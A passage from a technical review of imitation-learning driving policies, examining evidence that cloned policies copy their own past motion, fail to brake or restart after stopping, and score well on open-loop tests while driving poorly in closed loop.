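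The version without optical flow needed about 19 interventions in 5.8 km, and the version with it needed about 21 in 5.3 km. Latching would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is small, and Hawke and colleagues called the two versions largely comparable. They had also added random noise to the flow during training to stop the policy from copying its current speed and steering, so the test is weak evidence of how a policy trained without that noise would behave. They also tried the more obvious method, stacking several past frames, but reported only that it "did not perform well".

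The gap is clearer in simulation, where Wen and colleagues found in 2021 that a policy given a single frame drove significantly better in CARLA than one given a history of frames. But their score measures overall driving, as does the score in a comparison of planners with and without motion history in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy could score lower on either by braking for too long or never setting off, even if it steered perfectly.

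## What is the evidence that braking and slowing repeat themselves?

A policy that copies its last action may never start braking if it is cruising, or never release the brake if it is braking. The braking studies that Spencer and colleagues grouped together include both failures. De Haan's dashboard-lamp example describes a car that keeps braking, while Bansal's stop-sign example describes one that never starts to brake.

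Both failures lower the score on recordings by the same amount, because every spell of braking has one start and one end. In the invented drive, the car cruises for 20 seconds and then brakes for 4 seconds behind a slower car. Suppose that once the slower car appears, a policy has only a 5% chance per step of starting to brake, but reliably continues if the last action was braking. On average it starts two seconds late, so at 15 metres per second it brakes 30 metres too late. In an open-loop test, the policy is probably wrong at the step where the driver starts to brake, but by the next step the recorded last action is "brake", so the policy gets the rest right. Its score is only 0.35 percentage points below that of a policy with a 90% chance per step of starting.

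Braking too late and never releasing the brake look different on the road. Late braking needs no earlier mistake, since a policy that has driven perfectly up to a stop sign has the same history as a human driver at that point. It usually ends in a collision within seconds. Braking that never ends can follow a false alarm or a correct stop, and it leaves the car blocking traffic, running out of time or being hit from behind. The extreme case is a stopped car that fails to restart. A test that counts only crashes into the car ahead will therefore miss most cases of braking that never ends.

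### Kuefler's highway drivers

Kuefler and colleagues wanted to simulate human drivers on highways. They used recordings of traffic on about 640 metres of US 101 in Los Angeles and about 500 metres of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 45 minutes from each road at ten frames a second. At each step, a policy received 51 numbers and set the car's acceleration and turn rate. Eight of the numbers described the car and its lane, including the car's speed. Forty gave the distance and relative speed of the nearest vehicle along each of 20 beams around the car. The other three indicated whether the car was colliding, off the road or driving in reverse.

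Kuefler and colleagues left the previous action out of the 51 inputs because they had found that policies could come to rely on it at the expense of everything else. They had tried replacing it with random noise early in training, presumably so that the network would learn to use the road first, but including the previous action still made the policies worse. One possible reason is that a network can still learn to copy the previous action once the real value replaces the noise.

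They give no figures for any of this and do not say whether the cars braked badly, steered badly or both. As a first-hand report of an experiment, this is better evidence than a hypothetical example, but it doesn't support either braking failure in particular.

The same paper compares policies with and without a memory of earlier inputs. Kuefler and colleagues trained some by behaviour cloning and others by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, the policy drives in a simulator during training and earns a reward when a second network classifies its driving as human. Memory improved the GAIL policies but mostly not the cloned ones. One would expect this if memory makes cloned policies more likely to copy their previous actions, since a GAIL policy that did so would crash during training and lose reward. Kuefler and colleagues explained the result more generally, saying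 that small errors accumulate when a cloned policy drives and that memory alone doesn't prevent this.

The cloned policy with memory matched human accelerations poorly, mostly because its own were too small. This could come from repeating gentle cruising or from averaging over many plausible human responses. On straight road, the GAIL policy with memory kept alternating between slight left and slight right turns, which is almost the opposite of latching.

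The simulated runs lasted at most ten seconds, which is too short to distinguish a car that brakes for too long from one that would never release the brake. The results also show that a model can fail to start braking without copying its past actions. One baseline had no access to past actions and ignored the road, drawing every action from the same fixed distribution. It never braked hard and often crashed.

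The same Stanford group seems to have later become less strict about what the policy could observe. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2017 results again but lists the car's own acceleration and turn rate among the inputs. The policy sets both quantities, so their current values nearly reveal its previous action. Perhaps this information is safer in GAIL than in behaviour cloning, because GAIL training exposes the policy to the results of copying.

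### The stop sign in ChauffeurNet

Bansal and colleagues trained ChauffeurNet on about 26 million examples, equivalent to 60 days of continuous driving. They first removed long segments in which the car stood still, which would also have removed many frames where staying stopped was correct. The network received overhead images of the map, the traffic lights and other road users, and a trail of dots marking the car's own positions over the last eight seconds. It planned a path two seconds ahead, and a separate controller turned it into steering and braking.

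They were concerned that the network could "cheat" by extrapolating the trail. It might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail already showed the car slowing down, and then it would never stop when driving itself.

Suppose a human driver approaches the sign at 10 metres per second and brakes steadily to a stop over five seconds. ChauffeurNet marks the car's past positions with a trail of dots, one every 0.2 seconds, and each pixel covers 20 centimetres, so the dots start out 10 pixels apart. After 0.6 seconds of braking, the latest gap is 9 pixels. For more than four of the five seconds, the trail alone shows that the car is slowing, and the network can predict further slowing without using the sign. In closed loop, the trail records the network's own driving. Because the network has not braked, the dots stay 10 pixels apart, and it could drive past the sign at full speed.

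This outcome is plausible but not inevitable. Because ChauffeurNet plans two seconds ahead, it must also predict the slowing in frames from just before the driver touches the brake. The trail does not yet show any slowing in those frames, so a network that only extrapolates will get up to ten of them wrong at every stop. Training to reduce these errors would push the network somewhat toward using the sign. Bansal and colleagues wrote only that a network "may" learn to ignore the sign, and they did not report training one that did.

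Their precaution, past-motion dropout, hides the trail of the car's past positions in a random half of the training examples, leaving only its current position. The network then has to predict the driver's next two seconds from the map, the lights and the other traffic. It also loses its best evidence of the car's speed. In one example with the trail hidden, its prediction of the next position was spread out along the road, as expected if the car could be going at almost any speed. The network can still copy the trail in the other half of the examples, so it isn't obvious in advance that hiding it half the time is enough.

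The paper can't settle that question. Bansal and colleagues compared five models, adding one ingredient after another, but even the simplest used past-motion dropout. They therefore didn't measure the dropout's separate effect or show the failure it was supposed to prevent. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018), a blog post about the same system, explains the purpose of the dropout but adds no comparison.

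### What happened when ChauffeurNet drove

All five models handled simple situations well in simulation, including 20 stop-sign scenarios. Bansal and colleagues then tested the full model in 20 scenarios both with and without the stop sign drawn on the map, and it behaved correctly every time. In an example published by Waymo, the car comes to a full stop at a sign, but not when the experimenters delete the sign from the input.

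The finished system did respond to stop signs, whereas a policy with the fault in the example should have driven past them. However, each simulated run began by replaying at least eight seconds of driving to fill in the trail of past positions. If the replayed car had already begun to slow when the network took over, a policy that only continued the car's past motion would also have stopped. The strength of the test therefore depends on how far the car was from the sign when the network took over, and Bansal and colleagues don't report those distances.

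Bansal and colleagues' harder tests did reveal a braking failure, but it was the opposite of the one in their example. In 20 runs behind a slower car, the simplest model slowed down properly in 15 and braked to a standstill in the other five, where it got stuck. In 20 runs with a car parked at the side of the road, it drove round the car in four, hit it in ten and got stuck behind it in six. The model got stuck even though it had been trained with past-motion dropout, which hid the trail half the time.

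The second model's training data also included artificially disturbed paths, in which the car starts up to half a metre out of position and has to return to its route. This model did not get stuck in any run of either test, although it still hit the parked car in nine of 20 runs. The simplest explanation is that the first model got stuck because it had reached unfamiliar situations. Copying of its own braking can't be ruled out, though, because a disturbed path also makes the trail a worse guide to what comes next, so the new examples might also have discouraged extrapolation.

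Bansal and colleagues also ran an open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples. The simplest model stayed closer to the recorded paths than the full model did, even though the full model was a far better driver. This shows how misleading an open-loop score can be, but it doesn't measure latching, because both models had the same past-motion dropout. The full model's training also penalized collisions and leaving the road. In about half of the examples, it penalized straying from the human's line but not differences in position or speed along it. One would expect these differences in training to make the full model match the recorded positions less closely.

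The models' ranking also depends on the recordings used to test them. On recordings that contained disturbed paths, the simplest model made larger errors than the model trained on such paths.

### Comparisons with the history removed

In *CCIL*, Guo, Jing and colleagues (2023) ran the comparison missing from the ChauffeurNet paper, using a different network. One version of the network received the car's past positions, a second received them with 50% dropout during training, and a third never received them. They trained the network on 100 hours of urban driving released by the ride-hailing company Lyft and tested it in closed loop on 16,220 scenes of about 25 seconds each.

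| Car's own past positions | Scenes with a collision | Scenes off the road | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always given | 20.3% | 19.2% | 5.50 m |
| Hidden in half of training | 14.1% | 5.0% | 4.15 m |
| Never given | 3.3% | 0.6% | 1.23 m |

Dropout clearly helped in this network, and removing the history helped much more. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from better braking. Guo and colleagues counted a scene as "off the road" if the car strayed more than two metres sideways from the human's path, and dropout reduced these scenes by about three quarters but collisions by less than a third. The collision figure also combines two braking failures. A policy that brakes too late hits the car in front, and one that brakes for no reason gets hit from behind because the other vehicles in the simulator repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy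 does.

*CCIL* attributes the harm to covariate shift. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) attributes a similar result to causal confusion. Its model simulates all the road users in a scene together. When the model received their full past trajectories, the simulated traffic accelerated or slowed down too much in closed loop and ended up far from where the real traffic had gone. The researchers interpreted this as copying of past motion. A version trained with 50% dropout and given only the current state when it ran did better on every measure.

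Slowing down too much suggests braking that lasts too long, and speeding up too much could include failing to start braking, so this is some evidence for both failures. But the researchers did not report how often each occurred. They also changed two things at once, in training and in use, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of dropout alone.

Wen and colleagues' traffic-light example is about braking that never ends. In their 2021 paper, they also showed a drive in the CARLA simulator in which a policy given a history of images speeds into a slow-moving car. This is an observed failure to brake, but it is a single example, chosen to promote a method that avoids the crash.

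### A model that brakes too little

The most direct test of a failure to start braking is *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026). It studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that receives images from four cameras and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The test used 38 simulated scenes, reconstructed from real driving, in which another car was ahead in the same lane. In one version of each scene the car ahead drove on as recorded, and in the second it stopped.

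In 24 of the scenes, the model had to brake to avoid a collision. It never hit the other car when that car drove on, but it hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24. It had responded, typically going about 2 metres per second slower than in the matching run, but it hadn't slowed enough. The failure is therefore milder than in Bansal's stop-sign example, where the car doesn't slow down at all.

Poor vision and an inability to brake don't fully explain the crashes. In a separate set of simulated scenes, a simple classifier could almost always detect from the model's internal visual features whether an obstacle was in the road. When Cercola and colleagues fed the stopped car's exact position into the planning process, without retraining the model, all 24 collision-prone scenes ended without a crash.

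One argument is that the car's own speed history influences the plan too much compared with the obstacle. Removing the history changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras did. That comparison probably overstates the problem, because even an ideal planner would need to know the car's current speed to predict where it would be in six seconds.

A second piece of evidence comes from 273 moments of real driving with a stationary object ahead. The distance the model planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and only 0.01 with the distance to the object. But most of the objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required the car to brake, so a good human driver might have produced similar correlations.

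None of this shows that the model repeats its last action in particular. A test of that would keep the scene and current speed the same and change only whether the car had recently been slowing down. The model would be latching if it braked much harder when its history showed braking.

Cercola and colleagues also tested VaVAM, which plans from video and has no separate speed input. It crashed in the same closed-loop scenes as Alpamayo-1.5 and at the same rate, so the failure doesn't require a direct speed reading. VaVAM also left the drivable area in most runs, which makes its crashes harder to interpret. But when the experimenters replaced the moving clip with a single repeated frame, as if the car were standing still, VaVAM planned paths too short to reach the obstacle, which suggests that it had been inferring its own motion from the video.

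## Why does a stopped car fail to start again?

A car stopped at a red light has to pull away while its speed is still zero, and the inertia problem makes that difficult. Codevilla and colleagues described the problem in 2019 and counted how often it ended a drive in the CARLA simulator.

Codevilla and colleagues' expert driver was a program that could read the exact position of every car and pedestrian. It drove around Town01, a suburban map with 2.9 km of road, at 35 km/h on straight stretches and about 15 km/h in turns. It stopped for red lights and for any pedestrian or car less than five metres ahead, and it never changed lanes or overtook. The team recorded more than 400 hours of this driving at ten steps a second, and kept 100 hours after removing duplicates and simulation failures. They trained their policies on 10 of those hours by default.

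The researchers who recorded the expert sometimes pushed the steering off course so that the recordings would show the expert recovering from a drift. They describe no similar disturbance that made the expert stop for no reason, so the recordings probably contain no examples of the expert starting again after such a stop.

If the expert waits 30 seconds at a light, that produces 300 steps at zero speed, and the expert presses the throttle only at the last one. Based on speed alone, the odds against pulling away are 299 to 1. A policy can also use the light's color, but in an unfamiliar town it may not recognize a green light with much confidence. If seeing the light multiplies the odds of going by 100, staying stopped remains about three times as likely as going.

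The training penalty can keep the car stopped even when staying still is only somewhat more likely than going. Codevilla and colleagues penalized the absolute difference between the policy's output and the expert's, and a policy minimizes that penalty by predicting the median of the likely values. When staying still is more likely than going, the median is zero throttle. The car doesn't move, so its next input is almost the same as its last one, and the policy outputs zero throttle again.

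NoCrash, the closed-loop test by Codevilla and colleagues, has 25 drives each on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The town and the weather can each be familiar from training or new, and the new town, Town02, has 1.4 km of road. Running a red light counts as a failure only if it leads to a collision. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still, with no attempt to use the throttle, for at least 8 seconds before time ran out.

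This criterion shows that a car isn't moving, but not why. It would include a car that mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, and perhaps one that was properly waiting at a red light when time ran out.

### More recordings, more stalling

Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and found that the share of drives that failed because of inertia rose with the amount of data. They attribute this to the variety of the recordings growing too slowly, because extra hours mostly add more examples of common behaviour. Most of their best success rates came from policies trained on 10 hours.

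They also list how the drives ended for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours. A drive lost to inertia always ends in a timeout, so there can be no more of these failures than timeouts. The table gives the percentage of drives that timed out.

| Test conditions | Empty, 10 h | Empty, 100 h | Regular traffic, 10 h | Regular traffic, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
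| New weather | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| New town | 12.7 | 7.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| New town and weather | 4.0 | 42.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 |

Nearly all of the increase occurred in the new town with new weather. In the new town with familiar weather, the policy trained on more data timed out less often. Chance may have contributed to the increase, because training the same network twice can produce quite different driving, and the figures apparently come from only one trained network for each amount of data, averaged over three runs of the benchmark.

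Codevilla and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks that were not pretrained on ordinary photographs, training four for each amount of data. Inertia again became more common as the data grew, yet these networks had their highest success rates with 100 hours of data. A policy can therefore stall more often and still complete more drives if the extra data prevents enough other failures.

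Greater caution at traffic lights doesn't explain the 42% either. On empty streets in the new town and weather, the policy trained on 100 hours timed out far more often than the one trained on 10 hours, but it also ran red lights more often (78% of the time, compared with 64%).

Standing still may be the easiest behavior to learn from recordings of expert driving. When Codevilla and colleagues trained an older, eight-layer network on these recordings, it failed to learn the more complex actions and fitted only the parts where the expert waits at a light.

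### Predicting the speed from the picture

Codevilla and colleagues added a second task to make the policy depend less on its speed reading. Their network processes the camera image and the speed reading separately, then combines them to choose the steering, throttle and brake. For the second task, an added branch predicts the car's current speed from the image features alone. Training this branch pushes those features to include visible signs of how fast a car would be going, such as free space ahead, a bend or the state of a traffic light.

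Most recorded cars, for example, are moving at green lights and standing at red ones. Training a network to predict speed from the image therefore gives it another training signal for distinguishing red lights from green. The policy can then use the color of the light when its speed reading is zero.

In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The large gain on empty streets fits the inertia explanation, since a car there rarely has to stop except at traffic lights. But success rates don't measure stalls directly, and better image features could also help the car stay on the road. In the new town with familiar weather, the gain on empty streets was only 6 points.

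The gains of 2 and 11 points in traffic are hard to interpret because they are smaller than the variation between trainings. Codevilla and colleagues trained the improved policy 12 times with different random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. They estimated the variation in its success rate at 4% on empty streets, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. Without the earlier training on photographs, the variation was 23%, 26% and 42%.

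They also compared two policies that had the same design and were trained on the same recordings, differing only in their random seed. One braked less readily and ran into other vehicles more often. The other completed more drives but timed out more often, because it tended to stop even when there was no danger. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cases of inertia after adding speed prediction, which they called "not a final solution."

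### Fewer stalls, more crashes

A stall rate means little without a collision rate, because a car that never stops can't fail to restart. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) measured both on 100 drives in each of two CARLA towns. It attributed a failed drive to inertia if the car was almost motionless for at least 15 seconds before time ran out, nearly twice as long as Codevilla and colleagues required.

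CIM takes its path from an existing planner, DIM, but sets the speed separately. One network compresses an overhead picture of the surrounding vehicles into 128 numbers. A statistical test then selects the numbers whose past values help predict the expert's speed. Only two pass, both related to the vehicle in front. A small network predicts the next speed from the last three values of each.

The table compares CIM with DIM, a second planner called RIP, and a car that follows DIM's path at constant speed. The last two rows show altered versions of CIM. One skips the statistical test and uses all 128 numbers. The other uses a compression method with less emphasis on giving each number a separate meaning.

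| Method | Stalls, Town01 | Collisions, Town01 | Stalls, Town02 | Collisions, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| DIM | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
| CIM | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| CIM, all 128 numbers | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| CIM, mixed numbers | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

The constant-speed car never stalled but had a collision in 71% of its drives. The version of CIM with mixed numbers had the fewest collisions, mainly because it was stuck most of the time. Samsami and colleagues therefore ranked the methods by the sum of their stall and collision rates. They attribute the trade-off to throttle, since a policy that applies more of it gets moving more readily but also drives faster and hits more cars.

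CIM stalled and collided less often than DIM and RIP, so reducing stalls doesn't always mean accepting more collisions. Finding the causes of the expert's speed may not be why CIM stalled less, because the version that skipped the causal test stalled slightly less often than CIM, although it collided more. A simpler explanation is that CIM predicts its speed from the positions of other vehicles and doesn't receive its own speed directly.

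CIM also receives no information about traffic lights, so it has one less reason to stop, and running a red light doesn't count against it in either of the study's two rates. Part of its low stall rate may therefore come from having an easier task. Samsami and colleagues considered the missing information harmless because a car near a light usually has another car in front of it.

In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues kept the inputs that seem most likely to cause latching: the car's speed and the steering, acceleration and brake values from the previous step. Their policy first predicts whether the car should stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and then chooses the controls. It learns to make this prediction from the reasons for stopping that Codevilla's expert program had logged.

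Using Codevilla's 8-second criterion, they compared this policy with one that chose the controls directly. In the familiar town and weather, the share of drives that failed because of inertia fell from 17% to 1% on empty streets, from 9% to 1% in regular traffic and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic. In dense traffic, collisions with vehicles also fell, from 33% to 11%, while collisions with pedestrians changed little. Giving the policy the expert's reasons for stopping seems to reduce stalls without making its driving more dangerous.

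The paper's figures for new weather are less reliable. It reports that inertia ended 40% of the simpler policy's drives on empty streets, but the same policy completed 72% of those drives, so at most 28% can have failed. All six inertia rates for new weather are exactly twice the timeout rates it gives elsewhere, which suggests a calculation error. The improvement would remain if all six rates were halved.

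Cultrera and colleagues also suspect that speed prediction overcorrects for inertia and so causes collisions. Codevilla and colleagues list collisions for the policy with speed prediction but give no collision data for the same policy without it, so their results can't show whether speed prediction causes them.

A stalled car can look safe if the benchmark mainly counts collisions. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance model already used on real roads, in a simulator built from recordings of real streets. Openpilot had the best collision score of the seven systems they compared but completed only 22% of its route on average, the least of any. They note that openpilot often stalled, which inflated its safety scores, and that its planned path shrank toward a stop as it drove.

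They don't attribute these stalls to inertia. Openpilot can keep its lane and follow another car but can't turn at intersections, so the simulator required more than it had learned to do. The stalls are not evidence that openpilot fails to restart on the road.

### Stalling without a speedometer

A policy that doesn't know its speed can still get stuck, so a false link between low speed and no throttle may not explain every stall. Chitta, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *TransFuser*, trained a policy that planned the car's next positions from camera and laser-scanner data taken at a single moment, with no speed reading. It got stuck in CARLA often enough for them to add a rule. If the car had not moved for 55 seconds, longer than they expected any red light to last, a controller made it creep forward at up to 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, unless the scanner detected something just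 ahead.

They then trained a second version that did receive the car's speed, and tested both versions with and without the creeping rule on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. The infraction score in the table starts at 1 and falls with each collision or red-light violation.

| Speed reading | Creeping rule | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 78.3% | 0.63 |
| No | Yes | 92.3% | 0.62 |
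| Yes | No | 64.3% | 0.65 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.2% | 0.52 |

The speed reading made the problem worse, but the policy also stalled without it. The version with speed was trained only once, but the 14-point gap between the two versions without creeping is much larger than the variation between trainings of the default version, which used creeping. The best and worst of those trainings differed by less than two points in route completed.

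Chitta and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in the recordings also contributes, because a stationary car in dense traffic usually stays stationary. A policy could learn this without a speed reading. The recorded car was usually standing still when it was at a stop line or just behind another car, so the policy may associate the view from those places with not moving.

The creeping rule gives this idea some support. It moves the car forward by at most 6 metres, and this often got the car going again even though the policy had no speed reading. In the version with a speed reading, creeping changes both the view and the speed, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would keep the view of a green light fixed and change the speed reading from zero to that of a slowly moving car.

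Creeping barely changed the infraction score of the policy without a speed reading. For the policy with one, it lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.52, so the extra distance came with more violations. The trade-off between stalls and collisions therefore seems to depend on the policy as well as on how strongly it is pushed to move.

By contrast, Cultrera and colleagues' policy did worse when they replaced its speed and previous controls with random numbers. Its success rate in the familiar town fell from 98% to 82% on empty streets and from 90% to 50% in regular traffic. The policies' different outputs may explain this. TransFuser plans positions and leaves the pedals to a separate controller that can use the speed, whereas Cultrera's policy has to set the throttle and brake itself.

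### Other reasons for standing still

Sometimes a car stays stopped because the policy has misread the scene. Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 drives in which their improved policy had stalled at a traffic light. They took the part of the image that most influenced the policy's decision to stop and searched the training data for the most similar image features. When the car was stuck at a green light, the closest matches contained a red light in 56% of cases, a crossing pedestrian in 18% and a vehicle in 3%.

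Those features come from the image before the policy combines it with the car's speed, so the speed reading can't have produced the resemblance. In these cases, the policy may be responding correctly to a light it mistakes for red. But red and green lights look alike in most respects, and Cultrera and colleagues don't give comparable percentages for cars that restarted normally, so the 56% is weak evidence of how often misperception causes a stall. The figure also covers only the few failures that remained after they had dealt with most of the inertia.

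In other cases, the traffic light is outside the camera's view. *Imitation Learning for End to End Vehicle Longitudinal Control with Forward Camera* (2018) notes that a camera with a 60-degree field of view can't see some French traffic lights once the car has stopped in the required place. Nothing in the image then changes when the light turns green, so a policy that relies on that camera has no visual cue to start.

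The same paper describes a milder problem at a barrier. Many of the recorded images came from just beyond the barrier, where it was out of the camera's view and the car was still moving slowly after a restart. Other recordings showed cars passing an open barrier much faster. The policy could not distinguish the two cases and predicted a speed in between. When the researchers removed the restarts from the training data, the policy always predicted a higher speed.

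A simulated expert creates a similar difficulty if it reacts to things that the policy can't see, because its stops then seem to have no cause. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed a CARLA expert so that it ignored traffic lights and road users outside the policy's camera view. They also made it slower in poor visibility and more careful near hazards. Training the same policy design on the new expert raised its driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on one benchmark and from 83.6 to 84.9 on another. The improvement suggests that unseen causes matter, but the changes were made together and the score combines many kinds of failure, so it doesn't measure how much unseen causes contribute to stalls.

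Losing sight of the signal can also make a car drive on when it should stop. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained a policy whose camera couldn't see the stop marking on the road once the car was on top of it. The policy often slowed down for the marking, then drove on when it went out of view. When they made the controller remember the marking, stop-sign violations fell from 1.35 to 0.26 per kilometre. What a policy does when the signal is out of view probably depends on what the expert usually did in similar views.

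In the same paper, Jaeger and colleagues examine a third possibility, that a policy hesitates because it averages between stopping and going. The expert chose one of four target speeds: 29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h. A policy trained to predict future positions, as TransFuser does, produced target speeds across the whole range in between. In one example, it approached a green light with a target speed of 20.5 km/h, which they attribute to uncertainty about whether the light would turn red.

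Averaging can explain a slow start better than a permanent stop. If a policy gives a 90% chance to standing still and a 10% chance to driving at 29 km/h, the average is 2.9 km/h, so a car driven at the average speed would roll forward and soon have a different view. A policy that always chose the most likely speed would keep the car stopped.

Jaeger and colleagues found that their policy completed 88% of its routes whether it took the most likely of the four speeds or an average weighted by their probabilities. Choosing the most likely speed therefore didn't cause noticeably more stalls, perhaps because the training gave extra weight to the rarer speeds. Averaging did reduce collisions with vehicles, from 1.25 to 0.83 per kilometre.

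Even a good driver can stay stopped for a long time. The expert that recorded TransFuser's training data got stuck 0.13 times per kilometre in heavy traffic, slightly more often than TransFuser with its creeping rule (0.10). The expert had access to every vehicle's position and had no habit of copying, but it waited whenever it predicted a collision.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) measured how much time eight recent driving systems spent stationary on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive simulator benchmark. The best driver of the eight, a rule-based program called PDM-Lite, was stationary 20% of the time. A learned planner called SparseDriveV2 was stationary only 7% of the time but had a lower driving score. The two weakest drivers, UniAD and VAD, were stationary 46% and 48% of the time. The paper reports that weaker models get stuck more often but does not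 give a cause. A car that had left its route or stopped against an obstacle would add to the stationary time, as would a car with inertia.

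## Why can a planner that leans on its own motion score well and drive badly?

Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained the same driving network with and without a record of the car's past positions, then measured how well each version predicted recorded driving and how well it drove. They used the video game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator and the game's navigation system as the expert. The expert drove 1,000 random routes, which produced 2.5 million frames at 12 frames a second, or about 58 hours of driving.

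The network received the view from a dashboard camera and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which the system drew from the camera view. In the version with motion history, the overhead picture also showed where the car had been. At each step the network chose one of nine actions, combining left, straight or right with fast, slow or stop. Each version drove ten runs at each of eight locations that were not in the training data, and a run lasted about ten minutes of game time. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's own driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

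Wang and colleagues drew the overhead picture with either the car's direction of travel or north at the top. They also tried adding a road map instead of the history.

| Top of picture | Added input | Prediction error | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | None | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
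| Direction of travel | Motion history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Direction of travel | Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 ± 4.49 | 4.12 ± 4.42 |
| North | None | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 ± 1.14 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North | Motion history | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 ± 0.98 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |
| North | Road map | 0.975 | 213.79 | 1.92 ± 3.37 | 3.46 ± 4.02 |

The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. (Wang and colleagues call it perplexity, but a true perplexity can't be below 1.) In the first view, adding history reduced the error from 0.989 to 0.834, so the typical probability of the expert's action rose from 37% to 43%. But the car drove about half as far between interventions and collided nearly twice as often.

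In the north-up view, history again improved the predictions, but the distance between interventions fell by 59%. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the result as a case of causal confusion but left out the north-up figures, which make the finding more convincing.

The absolute numbers need some care. The paper gives the distance between interventions as 269, without a unit. If that is in metres, as seems likely, it doesn't match the rate of 1.30 interventions per 100 metres, which would mean one every 77 metres. Averaging the rates run by run could explain the mismatch, because a run in which the car hardly moves gets a very high rate. The spreads are also wide, especially for collisions, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what the spreads measure.

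The road map complicates the interpretation because it contains no record of past actions, yet in the first view it raised the intervention rate as much as history did. An extra input can evidently make a cloned policy drive worse without giving it anything to copy. But the map slightly worsened the predictions and shortened the distance between interventions by only 19% and 9%. History improved the predictions while making the driving much worse, which is what one would expect from copying. Wang and colleagues don't describe what the cars did before each intervention, so it is unclear how many had repeated an earlier action.

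### High scores without a camera

Wang and colleagues could see the two scores conflict in Grand Theft Auto because they ran both kinds of test. Researchers have compared many other planners only on an open-loop test, which uses nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore. The planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and its main score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took.

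Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a small network with no camera input, AD-MLP, in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023). Its input was 21 numbers encoding the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a much more elaborate camera-based planner.

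Given only the past path, AD-MLP had an error of 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration cut the error to 0.49, then adding velocity cut it to 0.35, and adding the command cut it to 0.29. The command reveals part of the answer because it is based on what the human driver did next in the recording. For example, it is "turn left" whenever the driver ended up more than two metres to the left within the next three seconds.

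AD-MLP's planned paths hit other road users 0.19% of the time, compared with 0.14% for VAD's, a difference of two or three of the 4,819 test samples. Zhai and colleagues, who built AD-MLP, called it an "impractical toy" and presented it as a criticism of the test rather than a way to drive.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected to AD-MLP's use of the car's past path as an input, because a human driver had produced that path and a planner that was driving would have to produce its own. They removed it and kept only the ego status and the command. They also added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross a kerb or other road boundary.

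| Planner | Uses cameras | Average path error | Collisions | Boundary crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at the current speed | No | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego status and command only | No | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with ego status | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD without ego status | Yes | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD with ego status | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
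| UniAD without ego status | Yes | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight-ahead driving, so simply keeping going has an average error of only 0.83 metres. That is lower than the error of either camera-based planner without ego status.

Straight roads can't explain why the network with only ego status did so much better than a baseline that just keeps going. A more likely reason is that the recorded motion reflects the human driver's reactions to what they saw. Suppose the driver notices a red light and begins to brake. A moment later, the car's acceleration is negative, and a planner can predict several more seconds of slowing without any information about the light. As in Bansal's stop-sign example, the planner can do this only while someone else decides when to brake.

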